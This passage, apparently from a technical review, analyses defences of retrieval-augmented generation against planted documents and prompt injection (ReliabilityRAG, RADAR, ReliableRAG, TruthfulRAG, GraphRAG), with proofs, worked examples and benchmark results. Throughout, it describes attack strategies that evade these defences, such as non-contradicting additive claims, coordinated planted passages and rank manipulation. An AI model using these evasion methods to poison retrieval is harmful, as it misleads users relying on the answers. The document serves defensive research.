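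The model receives whole documents in the last step, so the answer keeps details that RobustRAG's keyword list loses. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 out of 100, within a point of ordinary RAG. The first step still handles multi-hop questions poorly, as RobustRAG does.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee is simplest if the NLI model never makes a mistake. Let $k$ be the number of documents that yield an answer, and $k'$ the number of those that are planted. Suppose that the genuine answers are all consistent with each other, every planted answer contradicts every genuine one, and $k' < k/2$. The genuine documents then form a consistent set of size $k - k'$. Any consistent set that includes a planted document must leave out every genuine one, so it has at most $k'$ members. Since $k' < k - k'$, the maximum independent set is exactly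 the set of genuine documents.

Theorem 1 in Shen and colleagues' paper allows for errors. Let $m = k - k'$ be the number of genuine documents. The NLI model wrongly marks two genuine answers as contradictory with probability at most $\epsilon_1$, and misses a contradiction between a genuine answer and a planted one with probability at most $\epsilon_2$. The theorem requires

$$k' \le \frac{k}{5}, \qquad \epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m}, \qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m - 1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

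for some constants $0 < \mu < \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $0 < \delta < 1$, where $e \approx 2.718$. If $k$ is large enough, the maximum independent set then contains no planted document with probability at least $1 - e^{-O(k)}$. In words, if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the NLI model is accurate enough, the chance of selecting a planted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

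With ten documents, two of them planted, and $\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}$, the conditions require $\epsilon_1$ below 0.031 and $\epsilon_2$ below 0.23. The limit on $\epsilon_1$ tightens as documents are added, because more genuine documents create more pairs that the NLI model could mislabel. A model with $\epsilon_1 = 0.05$ fails the condition once there are ten genuine documents, whatever $\mu$ is. The exponential bound requires many documents, but an NLI model with a fixed error rate meets the conditions only up to a limited number. Real disagreement among genuine sources also counts towards $\epsilon_1$, even when the NLI model labels it correctly.

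Shen and colleagues also simulated sets of 10 and 20 documents, using error rates above those the theorem allows ($\epsilon_1 = 0.05$, and $\epsilon_2$ of 0.2 or 0.4). The chance that a maximum independent set included a planted document stayed near zero with up to about three planted documents out of 10, or seven out of 20.

The proof also assumes that the NLI model's errors on different pairs are independent. This assumption appears in the appendix but not in the theorem, and a small example shows how much the result depends on it.

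### An example with five documents

Suppose five documents answer "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" Documents 1, 2, 3 and 5 are genuine and name Sam Altman. Document 4 is planted and names Tim Cook. If the NLI model detects all four contradictions, the system selects {1, 2, 3, 5}.

Suppose the model misses each contradiction with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The system selects the planted document, document 4, only when the model misses its contradictions with documents 1, 2 and 3. If the model also misses the contradiction with document 5, the system selects all five documents. If it detects that contradiction, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} are both consistent sets of four, and the tie-break selects {1, 2, 3, 4}. The probability of selecting the planted document is therefore $0.3^3 = 0.027$.

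The same reasoning gives the probability for each rank the planted document could have.

| Rank of the planted document | Selected, if misses are independent | Selected, if misses all occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.084 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.3 |

The right-hand column is probably more accurate for short answers. The four genuine answers are all versions of "Sam Altman", so the NLI model compares the planted answer with nearly the same text four times and will tend to make the same mistake each time. An attacker who finds one wording that the model fails to flag may therefore pass every comparison. A miss rate of 0.3 is also plausible under attack, because the NLI model that Shen and colleagues used had an accuracy of about 91% on a standard test but only 70.2% on a test of deliberately difficult cases.

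Shen and colleagues tested the effect of NLI errors by reversing the result of each comparison with a fixed probability. Random reversals don't reproduce a mistake that many comparisons share. The test also suggests that some of the protection doesn't depend on accurate comparisons. At a reversal probability of 0.5, the graph is pure noise, yet Mistral-7B answered 51–55% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under a prompt injection attack. Ordinary RAG scored 49% with the attack at rank 1 and 12% with it at rank 10. Dropping irrelevant documents, and others more or less at random, may account for part of the difference.

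### Weighted sampling

A set of 50 documents has too many subsets to check, so ReliabilityRAG samples instead. Each document has a weight $w(x_i)$, and the weights sum to 1. In each of $T$ rounds, the system draws $b$ documents at random according to their weights, and the language model answers from that sample. The maximum independent set method then selects among the $T$ answers instead of the $k$ documents. Shen and colleagues mostly used $T = 20$, $b = 2$ and weights proportional to $0.9^{\,i-1}$, where $i$ is the document's rank.

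Let $\eta$ be the total weight of the planted documents. A sample contains none of them with probability $p = (1-\eta)^b$. Suppose that the selection step works as long as fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples contain a planted document. If $p > 1 - \alpha$, the probability of exceeding that fraction is at most

$$\exp\big(-2T\,(p - (1-\alpha))^2\big)$$

Shen and colleagues give an example with $\eta = 0.1$, $b = 2$ and $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p = 0.81$ and 20 rounds keep the probability of failure below 0.022. But the selection step tolerates corruption in nearly half of its inputs only when the NLI model is perfect, and Theorem 1 guarantees tolerance for only a fifth. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{5}$, the bound on the probability of failure after 20 rounds is 0.996, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering it to 0.022 would take about 19,000 rounds.

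The weights strongly affect which documents the system reads. The top document of 50 has a weight of about 0.10 and the last about 0.0006. Over 20 rounds of two draws, the chance of drawing a document at least once is about 99% for the first and 2% for the last. A planted document at the bottom does little harm, mainly because the system rarely reads it, but the system is just as likely to miss a genuine document there, even if it is the only one with the correct answer.

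### Search rank as a sign of reliability

Trusting higher-ranked documents makes sense if it is hard for an attacker to get a high rank. Shen and colleagues argue that it is, because search engines have spent more than two decades countering attempts to manipulate their rankings.

Their experiments don't test this argument. They started with Google results but reordered them with a separate relevance-scoring model, because Google's snippets were often cut off. They then put the attacker's text at a chosen rank. The tests measure the effect of a planted document at a given rank, but not how hard it is to reach that rank. If the ranking depends only on relevance, PoisonedRAG's methods can raise a planted document to the top. Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals outside web search, such as citation counts for academic papers or the author's seniority for company files.

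The table shows accuracy (%) with GPT-4o-mini when false text replaced one of ten documents. GPT-4o wrote the false text, which appeared ten times in the document.

| Method | RealtimeQA: no attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 | Natural Questions: no attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| AstuteRAG | 60 | 39 | 54 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
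| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 67 | 68 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.8 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack or when the planted document is ranked last, but it is weaker when the planted document is ranked first. On TriviaQA, it scored 60.4% with the planted document at rank 1, the same as RobustRAG and below AstuteRAG's 66.4%. With the planted document at rank 10, it scored 71.0%, the highest of the four methods.

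Sampling makes the planted document's rank matter more. With 50 documents, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA was 64% when the planted document was at rank 1 and 76% when it was at rank 50. In prompt injection tests with Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from roughly 22% at rank 1 to 1% at rank 50. At rank 1, the attack succeeded more often against ReliabilityRAG than against RobustRAG or AstuteRAG.

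Shen and colleagues also attacked several documents at once, always the lowest-ranked ones. For these tests, they replaced every document that lacked the correct answer with a rephrased copy of one that had it. In the original RealtimeQA data, only 26% of documents contained the answer word for word. With four of ten documents attacked by prompt injection, Mistral-7B scored about 52% with ReliabilityRAG and 26% with RobustRAG. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) points out that controlled attack positions and cleaned collections build ReliabilityRAG's assumption into its tests. It considers this a fair way to show a mechanism working, provided there are also controls in which the assumption fails.

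### RADAR and the minimum cut

A contradiction graph records conflict but not support. Two answers that confirm each other look the same as two unrelated answers, since neither pair has an edge. *RADAR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, uses both conflict and support.

RADAR also begins by generating an answer from each document alone, then discards uninformative answers. For each remaining pair of answers, an NLI model estimates support and contradiction in both directions. RADAR takes the geometric mean of the two directions to get a support score $M_{ij}$ and a contradiction score $C_{ij}$, so $M_{ij}$ is high only if each answer supports the other.

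From the support scores, RADAR computes each document's eigenvector centrality $v_i$, which is high when a document has strong support from other documents that are themselves central. It rescales these values so that the least central document has 0 and the most central has 1. It then builds a network with a node for each document and two extra nodes, a source and a sink. The edges have three kinds of capacity:

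- The edge from the source to document $i$ has capacity $S_i = v_i\, e^{-i/k}$, where $i$ is the document's rank. It is the cost of discarding the document.
- The edge from document $i$ to the sink has capacity $F_i = \sum_{j \ne i} C_{ij} v_j \big/ \sum_{j \ne i} v_j$, the average contradiction with the other documents, weighted by their centrality. It is the cost of keeping the document.
- The edge between documents $i$ and $j$ has capacity $M_{ij}$. It is the cost of keeping one and discarding the other.

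A cut divides the nodes into a group containing the source and a group containing the sink, and its cost is the total capacity of the edges it severs. RADAR keeps the documents on the source's side. If $y_i$ is 1 for a kept document and 0 for a discarded one, the cost of the cut equals the energy function

$$E(y) = \sum_i \big(y_i F_i + (1-y_i) S_i\big) + \sum_{i<j} M_{ij}\,|y_i - y_j|$$

Because no $M_{ij}$ is negative, a standard algorithm can find the lowest-energy choice exactly, in time that grows with the cube of $k$ instead of exponentially. Finally, RADAR drops any selected document whose answer's average cosine similarity to the other selected answers is below 0.3.

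### A cut through three documents

Suppose that documents 1 and 2 name Altman and document 3, which is planted, names Cook. Let the two Altman answers have support 0.9 and contradiction 0.05, and let each have support 0.1 and contradiction 0.8 with the Cook answer. The rescaled centralities are 1, 1 and 0. The capacities are then

$$S = (e^{-1/3},\ e^{-2/3},\ 0) = (0.72,\ 0.51,\ 0), \qquad F = (0.05,\ 0.05,\ 0.80)$$

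Keeping documents 1 and 2 gives a total penalty of $F_1 + F_2 + S_3 + M_{13} + M_{23} = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.30$. The table compares this with other choices and with a second case in which documents 2 and 3 are planted and only document 1 is genuine.

| Documents kept | Energy, document 3 planted | Energy, documents 2 and 3 planted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 2.22 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
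| None | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 1 only | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.57 | 0.30 |

The cut selects the true pair in the first case and the planted pair in the second, with the same low energy in both. In the second case, the genuine document is ranked first, but this doesn't help because $S_i$ multiplies the rank term by the document's centrality, which is 0. The algorithm is exact, so it always finds the set with the lowest energy, but that set can be false.

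When there are only two documents and they disagree, both have the same centrality. The rescaling formula then gives both a value of 0, so the capacities provide no basis for choosing between them.

### RADAR's results on a fixed set of documents

Chen and colleagues repeated ReliabilityRAG's tests with DeepSeek-V3 as the main language model. The next table gives percentages for RealtimeQA with one false document.

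| Defence | $k=10$, rank 1: accuracy | Attack success | $k=50$, rank 1: accuracy | Attack success | $k=50$, rank 50: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 57 | 44 | 53 | 74 | 12 |
| RobustRAG | 62 | 13 | 67 | 20 | 71 | 5 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 14 | 64 | 19 | 75 | 3 |
| RADAR | 70 | 11 | 71 | 7 | 76 | 3 |

RADAR's clearest advantage over ReliabilityRAG is with 50 documents and the planted one ranked first, where ReliabilityRAG's sampling often draws it. ReliabilityRAG does better on TriviaQA when the planted document is ranked 50th. Attacks in that setting succeeded on 15.2% of questions against RADAR and 4.4% against ReliabilityRAG, which rarely samples documents ranked that low.

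Both methods spend most of their time generating the separate answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests, each took 21 seconds per question with ten documents, while ordinary RAG took 2. With 50 documents, RADAR took 87 seconds and ReliabilityRAG took 43. Finding the cut took less than 0.01 seconds. Using Mistral-7B on their own hardware, Shen and colleagues measured 0.61 seconds for ReliabilityRAG and 0.17 for ordinary RAG.

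### Carrying a belief from one time step to the next

Search results change, and a system that answers the same question repeatedly could use its earlier answers to resist a sudden attack. RADAR does this by adding a memory node to the network to represent the previous answer.

The memory node has edges to the source, the sink and every current document. The capacity of its source edge combines two averages. The first, $\pi$, is how strongly the previous step's documents supported the answer. The second, $L$, is how strongly the current documents support it. RADAR treats them as a prior probability and a likelihood and applies Bayes' theorem:

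$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-L)}$$

The sink edge uses the same formula with contradiction scores in place of support scores. The formula uses $1 - L$ on the assumption that this is exactly the probability of finding this much support when the old answer is incorrect.

Suppose the previous documents supported the old answer at 0.8 and contradicted it at 0.1, while the new ones support it at 0.3 and contradict it at 0.6. The source edge has capacity 0.63 and the sink edge 0.14, so these two edges favour keeping the old answer despite the new evidence. If the system repeats that answer and the next step's documents have the same scores, the priors become 0.3 and 0.6. The source edge falls to 0.16 and the sink edge rises to 0.69, so the two edges now favour discarding the answer. The edges to the current documents also affect the result, but the example shows how the memory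 delays a change by one step. A poisoning campaign that lasts for two steps would produce the same numbers as a real change of chief executive.

To test the memory node, Chen and colleagues collected 500 questions with the top 50 Google results for several different years. The correct answer changed at least once for 77.8% of the questions. They gave the rival defences the current documents and all those from earlier years. The table shows percentages for DeepSeek-V3 with false documents.

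| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Rank 1: accuracy | Attack success | Rank 50: accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 25.7 | 53.2 | 30.8 | 46.5 |
| AstuteRAG | 73.5 | 47.9 | 16.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 |
| RobustRAG | 67.5 | 45.0 | 34.3 | 66.9 | 8.6 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70.6 | 53.9 | 27.5 | 67.9 | 5.3 |
| RADAR | 74.0 | 63.6 | 17.5 | 70.4 | 6.0 |

RADAR also needs far less storage, about 1 kilobyte per question instead of tens of megabytes of old documents. It was not always the most accurate defence when there was no attack. In another test, where the rival defences received only their previous answer, InstructRAG scored 83.1% and RADAR scored 74.0%. InstructRAG has the model explain how the documents lead to an answer.

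It is unclear how much the memory node contributes. Without an attack, the version of RADAR for fixed collections scored only 54.1% on these questions, 20 points below the version with memory. Yet the correct answer differed between adjacent years 68.3% of the time, so remembering the previous year's answer should often have hurt. The two versions also write the final answer differently. According to the published algorithm, the fixed version reads the selected documents, while the version with memory reads only the short answers after the first step. Its prompt also tells the model not to correct those answers, even if they seem outdated. This instruction could stop the model from replacing the answer for 2018 with a later year's answer learned in training, and may explain much of the gain.

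### What each method assumes about majorities and rank

Both methods need the genuine documents to outweigh the planted ones. ReliabilityRAG counts documents, and its guarantee gives explicit limits on $k'$. RADAR assumes that genuine evidence forms the dominant cluster of mutually supporting answers, and has no theorem linking the result to $k'$. An attacker may not need a majority to defeat either method. Suppose seven documents date an event, and the four genuine ones are split evenly between 1985 and 1986, while the three planted ones all give 1990. The planted documents are a minority, but they form both the largest consistent set and the largest cluster.

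The methods also use rank differently. In ReliabilityRAG's basic version, rank only breaks ties, so a larger group of planted documents is selected wherever it ranks. In the sampling version, the first of 50 documents has about 175 times the weight of the last. RADAR's rank term varies much less, from 0.98 to 0.37 over 50 documents, and has no effect on a document whose centrality is 0.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), who propose a rival defence in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, tested ReliabilityRAG against coordinated planted documents. For each Natural Questions question they attacked, they added three planted passages to the pool from which five were retrieved. At least one planted passage was retrieved for 94.1% of these questions, and all three for 52.9%. When any were retrieved, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against ReliabilityRAG, compared with 57.6% against undefended RAG.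 ReliabilityRAG's rate was 22.8% with one planted passage among the five, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 21.6%. Li, Guo and Xu state that their experiments do not challenge its formal guarantees.

RobustRAG had the same results in this test, which used short answers. If any two different answers contradict each other, the documents fall into groups that share an answer. The maximum independent set is then the largest group, so using the graph is equivalent to taking a vote.

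The high success rate with two planted passages in five does not conflict with the result for a perfect NLI model, even though fewer than half the passages are planted, because that result counts only documents that yield an answer. If only one of the three genuine passages contains the correct answer, the two planted ones outnumber it. Chen and colleagues' tests of prompt injection at several ranks are consistent with this explanation. When they attacked the top two of ten RealtimeQA documents, the attack succeeded on 32% of questions against ReliabilityRAG and 30% against RADAR.

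Two of Chen and colleagues' failure cases concern a football world cup, and in each, only one retrieved document was informative. For the 2015 question, that document was at rank 1, and when the attack replaced it, RADAR gave the attacker's answer. For the 2016 question, it was at rank 2, and a document planted at rank 1 became the more central of the two. RADAR then discarded the correct document, and the memory node preserved the previous year's answer.

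### Claims that add to the true answer

A planted document need not contradict the other documents. Suppose it states that Sam Altman is the CEO of OpenAI and has shared the post with Tim Cook since 2024. An answer that names only Altman doesn't rule this out, so an NLI model could correctly label the pair as neutral. The planted document then has no edges in the contradiction graph. A document without edges belongs to every maximum independent set, because adding it to any consistent set that lacks it makes that set larger. ReliabilityRAG will therefore select it, even if 19 of 20 documents are genuine and the NLI model makes no errors.

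RADAR would probably keep it too. The planted answer strongly supports the genuine ones, say with a score of 0.9, while they support it with a score of only 0.1, so the geometric mean is 0.3. With no contradictions, keeping the planted document adds no penalty, while discarding it adds a penalty of at least 0.3 for each genuine document that RADAR keeps. The final similarity check is unlikely to remove an answer that repeats the true one almost word for word.

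Shen and colleagues argue that a targeted attack must diverge from the genuine documents to succeed, and will therefore contradict them. This holds for a question with one short answer. The argument is less convincing for their motivating case, a company that wants its product mentioned in a search summary, because adding a product to a list of recommendations does not contradict the other recommendations.

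They did test one attack designed to avoid contradictions, a prompt injection that told the model to output "A or B", where A is the true answer and B the false one. With Mistral-7B, 50 documents and the attack at rank 1, the planted document entered the selected set for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall (57.8%, compared with 55.2% for the ordinary attack), because the model usually chose A when other documents supported it. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on RADAR, also with 50 documents and the attack at rank 1, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 8%. But "A or B" is a weak attack because it offers the true answer as an alternative. Neither paper tested a claim that A and B are both true, which would give the model no reason to choose between them.

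Attackers can also exploit the documents' full text. ReliabilityRAG compares only the short answers but passes whole documents to the language model. A planted document can answer the question correctly when read alone but contain other false statements that the NLI model does not check. RADAR's version with memory avoids this after the first step by passing on only the short answers.

Removing every unsupported addition would also discard correct information. Maria Ressa and Dmitry Muratov shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, but many of the documents that Chen and colleagues retrieved described the winners unclearly. Some of the short answers named only Ressa. These incomplete answers formed the dominant cluster, and RADAR discarded the complete answer.

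## Building reasoning chains from individually scored facts

In a contradiction graph, a planted document competes with other answers to the same question. It has a further advantage in a multi-hop question, because the answer to each step determines what the system looks for next. If a system answering the question about where OpenAI's CEO was born accepts Tim Cook as the CEO, it then finds genuine evidence about Cook. That evidence doesn't contradict Altman's biographies, because two people can have different birthplaces. A false claim at the last step is easier to catch, since a wrong birthplace for Altman would at least contradict the right one.

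A reasoning chain stores each step as a separate fact, so a defence can check each fact before relying on it. ReliableRAG has a language model rate the credibility of every fact. TruthfulRAG measures how much each chain changes the model's uncertainty, and HoG-GRAG tests whether each step leads to exactly one answer.

### Linking triples into a chain

Fang, Meng and Macdonald (2024), in *TRACE the Evidence*, introduced the chain-building procedure that ReliableRAG follows. They designed it to cope with irrelevant documents, not false ones. It works as follows:

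1. A language model reads each retrieved document separately and writes its content as triples, treating the document's title as one of the entities.
2. An encoder compares every triple with the question and the triples already in the chain. The most similar triples become candidates for the next step.
3. A language model receives the candidates as a multiple-choice list and gives a probability to each. Option A means that the chain already contains enough to answer the question.
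4. The system keeps several chains at once, a method known as beam search. A chain's confidence is the product of the probabilities of its choices, $\omega = \prod_i \rho_i$, and only the most confident chains continue to the next step.

The model that writes the answer then reads either the triples or the documents they came from.

On unpoisoned documents, with Llama 3 8B, the triples raised exact match from 45.40% to 53.05% on HotpotQA, from 16.14% to 33.43% on MuSiQue, and from 28.35% to 45.51% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing the facts in order. On the development sets, giving the model the 25 most relevant triples instead of a chain lowered the score by 7.6 to 18 points, while building the chain from whole sentences instead of triples lowered it by only 1.4 to 5 points.

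This procedure doesn't check whether a triple is true, so beam search can rank a chain that starts with a false triple above a true chain. Suppose the model gives the true Altman triple a probability of 0.6 at the first step and the false Cook triple 0.3. If the documents state Cook's birthplace more clearly than Altman's, the probabilities at the second step might be 0.9 for Cook's and 0.4 for Altman's. Multiplying the probabilities gives the false chain a confidence of 0.27 and the true chain 0.24.

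### ReliableRAG's credibility score

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a credibility score that affects which triples become candidates. A language model, GLM-4-Flash by default, gives each triple a score $\eta$ from 0 to 10 in advance. It considers whether the subject and object are real, then whether the relation between them holds. In the prompt's example, the triple stating that Albert Einstein was the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921 scores 0, because Einstein and the prize are real but the relation is false. The same statement about Wilhelm Röntgen in 1901 scores 10.

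At each step, ReliableRAG combines this score with the triple's relevance $\Phi$, the cosine similarity between the triple and the current query (the question plus the chain so far):

$$R = \alpha\,\Phi + (1-\alpha)\,\eta$$

The $K$ triples with the highest $R$ become the options for the next step. Jiang and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.4$. They do not mention rescaling, although the formula adds a similarity of at most 1 to a credibility score of up to 10. The example below divides credibility by 10 so that both terms have the same range.

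| Triple | Relevance | Credibility | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (OpenAI, CEO, Sam Altman) | 0.80 | 10 | 0.92 |
| (Apple, CEO, Tim Cook) | 0.60 | 10 | 0.84 |
| (OpenAI, CEO, Tim Cook), if the model recognises it as false | 0.85 | 2 | 0.46 |
| (OpenAI, CEO, Tim Cook), if the model believes it | 0.85 | 9 | 0.88 |

If the false triple has a credibility of 2, it ranks below a true but less relevant one, and enough credible triples would push it off the list of options. If its credibility is 9, it ranks second, and the language model may choose it because it seems to answer the first step.

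The model is prompted to rate triples using its internal knowledge, reasoning and inference, without seeing the question or the other documents. The score therefore checks each fact separately against the model's parametric knowledge. An attacker can't make a claim more credible by repeating it, since five copies of the Cook triple would all get the same rating. This is an advantage over graphs that count support, but the score is unreliable for facts that the model never learned or that have changed since its training.

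ReliableRAG has two ways of presenting the finished chains to the model that writes the answer. Triple-based synthesis (TBS) writes the triples out as short statements. Source-based synthesis (SBS) supplies the original documents, ranked by how many triples in the chains came from each.

### What the ideal setting supplies

Jiang and colleagues tested ReliableRAG on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. For the main results, they added one document per question, generated by GLM-4-Flash to support a wrong answer. They report results for an "ideal" setting and for one where a model produces the credibility scores.

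According to the appendix, the ideal setting gives every Wikipedia document a credibility score of 10 and every planted document a score of 1, so the system receives the correct label for every document. Each triple presumably inherits its document's score.

With these labels, the formula effectively removes the planted document. After rescaling, a genuine triple has a credibility advantage of $0.6 \times (1.0 - 0.1) = 0.54$. Since relevance has a weight of 0.4, a planted triple could overcome this only if its cosine similarity to the query were at least 1.35 higher. Similarities between real texts usually lie between 0 and 1, so a planted triple would not outrank a genuine one. Without rescaling, the planted triple's disadvantage would be ten times larger. The ideal results should therefore be compared with those of ordinary RAG without a planted document.

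The table shows exact-match scores for Llama 3 8B. Exclusion drops documents whose credibility scores fall below a fixed threshold, and the CrAM defence reduces the model's attention to doubtful documents.

| Method | Credibility scores | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | None | 18.9% | 16.1% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary RAG, nothing planted | None | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
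| Ordinary RAG, one planted document | None | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| CrAM | True labels | 50.8% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| ReliableRAG-TBS | True labels | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG-SBS | True labels | 55.1% | 43.7% | 30.9% |
| Exclusion | From a model | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |
| CrAM | From a model | 33.4% | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| ReliableRAG-TBS | From a model | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| ReliableRAG-SBS | From a model | 32.3% | 23.6% | 17.6% |

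A single planted document reduced ordinary RAG's score on HotpotQA from 49.9% to 19.3%, about what the model scored with no documents. With true labels, ReliableRAG-TBS reached 53.4%, slightly above ordinary RAG on clean documents. Its lead over that baseline was much larger on 2WikiMultiHopQA (21.9 points) and MuSiQue (10.2 points). These gains reflect better multi-hop reasoning, not better detection of false documents. Fang and colleagues obtained similar scores on clean documents with the same language model and encoder, though on more questions.

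An operator under attack has no true labels. When GLM-4-Flash supplied the scores instead, ReliableRAG-TBS lost 13.1 points on HotpotQA, 15.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 9.6 on MuSiQue. It then led exclusion by 1.7, 6.5 and 4.2 points, respectively. The HotpotQA lead is weak evidence because the standard error of a 40% score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. The results are more convincing when other models write the answer, with leads of 5.1 to 5.4 points for Gemma-7B and 4.8 to 9.4 points for Mistral-7B.

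Exclusion may also have been a weak baseline. Another baseline kept every document and listed the credibility scores in the prompt. It scored the same as exclusion on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue with all three models, and within 0.2 points on HotpotQA. The exclusion threshold must have removed very few documents, so a stricter one might have worked better.

Source-based synthesis was the better version on HotpotQA with true labels, but it did worse than exclusion with a model's scores. A likely reason is that it supplies whole documents, so one planted triple in a chain puts the entire planted document in the prompt.

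### Scoring a fact without its context

Jiang and colleagues measured how well GLM-4-Flash separates planted from genuine material, using the area under the ROC curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine item scores higher than a randomly chosen planted one, counting ties as half. Perfect scoring gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. The model reached 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single triples.

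Part of the difference comes from the labels, because a planted document contains some true statements and the test counts a high score for those as a mistake. A triple also gives the model less information to judge. A document about Tim Cook's move to OpenAI might give an impossible date or misdescribe the company, but the model can check the triple (OpenAI, CEO, Tim Cook) only against its memory of who runs OpenAI.

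ReliableRAG's central claim is that credibility should be assessed for each fact instead of each document. Its best results don't test this claim because they use ideal labels, which apply to whole documents. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version that ranked documents instead of triples by relevance and credibility. With ideal labels, it scored 47.9% on HotpotQA, 24.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.3% on MuSiQue. These scores are close to those of ordinary RAG on clean documents, as expected if the labels remove the planted document and no chain improves the reasoning. A more informative test would build chains from triples but give each triple the credibility score the model assigned to its document. The paper does not report this combination, although the model was much better at scoring documents than triples.

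Jiang and colleagues also used true labels to choose $\alpha = 0.4$, which gives credibility a weight of 0.6. That weight makes sense when the credibility scores are always right, but the best weight could be lower when they are often wrong.

### TruthfulRAG keeps what surprises the model

Liu, Shang and Zhang, in *TruthfulRAG*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, also turn retrieved documents into triples. Their concern is a model that prefers its outdated memory to newer documents. TruthfulRAG joins the triples into a knowledge graph, with entities as nodes and relations as edges, and finds the ten entities and ten relations most similar to those in the question. From each of these entities, it follows up to two edges and scores every resulting path $p$ by how many of the key entities $E$ and key relations $L$ it includes:

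$$\mathrm{Ref}(p) = \alpha\,\frac{|p \cap E|}{|E|} + \beta\,\frac{|p \cap L|}{|L|}$$

The ten best paths go to a filter based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. For an answer of $l$ tokens, where $p_i^{(t)}$ is the probability of candidate token $i$ at position $t$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l}\sum_i p_i^{(t)} \log_2 p_i^{(t)}$$

The system computes the model's uncertainty, $H$, for an answer from memory and again for an answer that uses the path. It keeps the path only if $H$ rises by more than a threshold $\tau$. Liu and colleagues reason that a path that makes the model less certain probably conflicts with the model's memory, and that the memory needs correcting rather than the path.

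Under knowledge poisoning, this rule can discard paths based on genuine documents and keep paths based on planted ones. Suppose the model, answering from memory, gives a 97% probability that Altman is the CEO, with an entropy of 0.19 bits. A path based on a genuine document raises that probability to 99%, so the entropy falls and the filter discards the path. A planted path splits the probability between Cook (40%), Altman (30%) and a third name (30%). The entropy rises by 1.38 bits to 1.57, and the filter keeps the path because the increase exceeds the threshold, which is $\tau = 1$ for most of the models tested.

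Entropy is also an imperfect sign of conflict. If the planted path makes the model 97% sure of Cook, the answer has changed completely, but the entropy is the same as before and the filter discards the path. The 3-bit threshold that Liu and colleagues set for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, is harder to explain. If the sum covers ten candidate tokens, as their settings suggest, entropy cannot exceed 3.3 bits, and almost no path would pass. They may have used a different scale in the experiments.

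With GPT-4o-mini, TruthfulRAG raised accuracy from 67.3% to 85.0% on RealtimeQA and from 73.1% to 81.1% on a version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, in which documents conflict with the model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini answered 68.7% of questions correctly from memory on a version of SQuAD without conflicts but only 11.2% on the version with them, which suggests that the altered answers in the documents count as correct even when they are false. The filter added little, since the graph alone scored 84.1% on RealtimeQA and 78.2% on the SQuAD version with conflicts.

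In Jiang and colleagues' tests with planted documents, TruthfulRAG with Llama 3 8B scored 38.1% on HotpotQA, 28.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.9% on MuSiQue. These scores were far above those of undefended RAG and within three points of ReliableRAG-TBS with model-assigned scores. So a system can recover much of the lost accuracy even if its filter was not designed to reject planted facts.

### False relations in a stored knowledge graph

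ReliableRAG and TruthfulRAG turn the documents into triples so they can select triples for each question. Other systems, including Microsoft's GraphRAG and the simpler LightRAG, build one knowledge graph from the whole collection and store it. A language model reads the collection in chunks, extracts entities and relations, and writes a description of each. GraphRAG also groups related entities into communities and summarises them. For each question, the system retrieves relevant entities, relations and summaries along with some of the original text.

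An attacker who can only add documents changes the graph indirectly. If the language model extracts a false relation from a planted document, the graph stores it alongside true relations, and every question that depends on the false relation is affected.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, found that PoisonedRAG's attack worked less well on graph-based RAG than on ordinary RAG. They give several reasons. The language model may leave out the false claim during extraction, and it tends to write an accurate description when the context contains both genuine and planted text. GraphRAG also ranks relations partly by the degree of their entities (the number of relations each has), so relations between established entities tend to rank above those involving an entity that appears only in a planted document. *KEPo* (2026) likewise reports that the success rate of attacks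 designed for ordinary RAG fell by up to 80% on graph-based systems.

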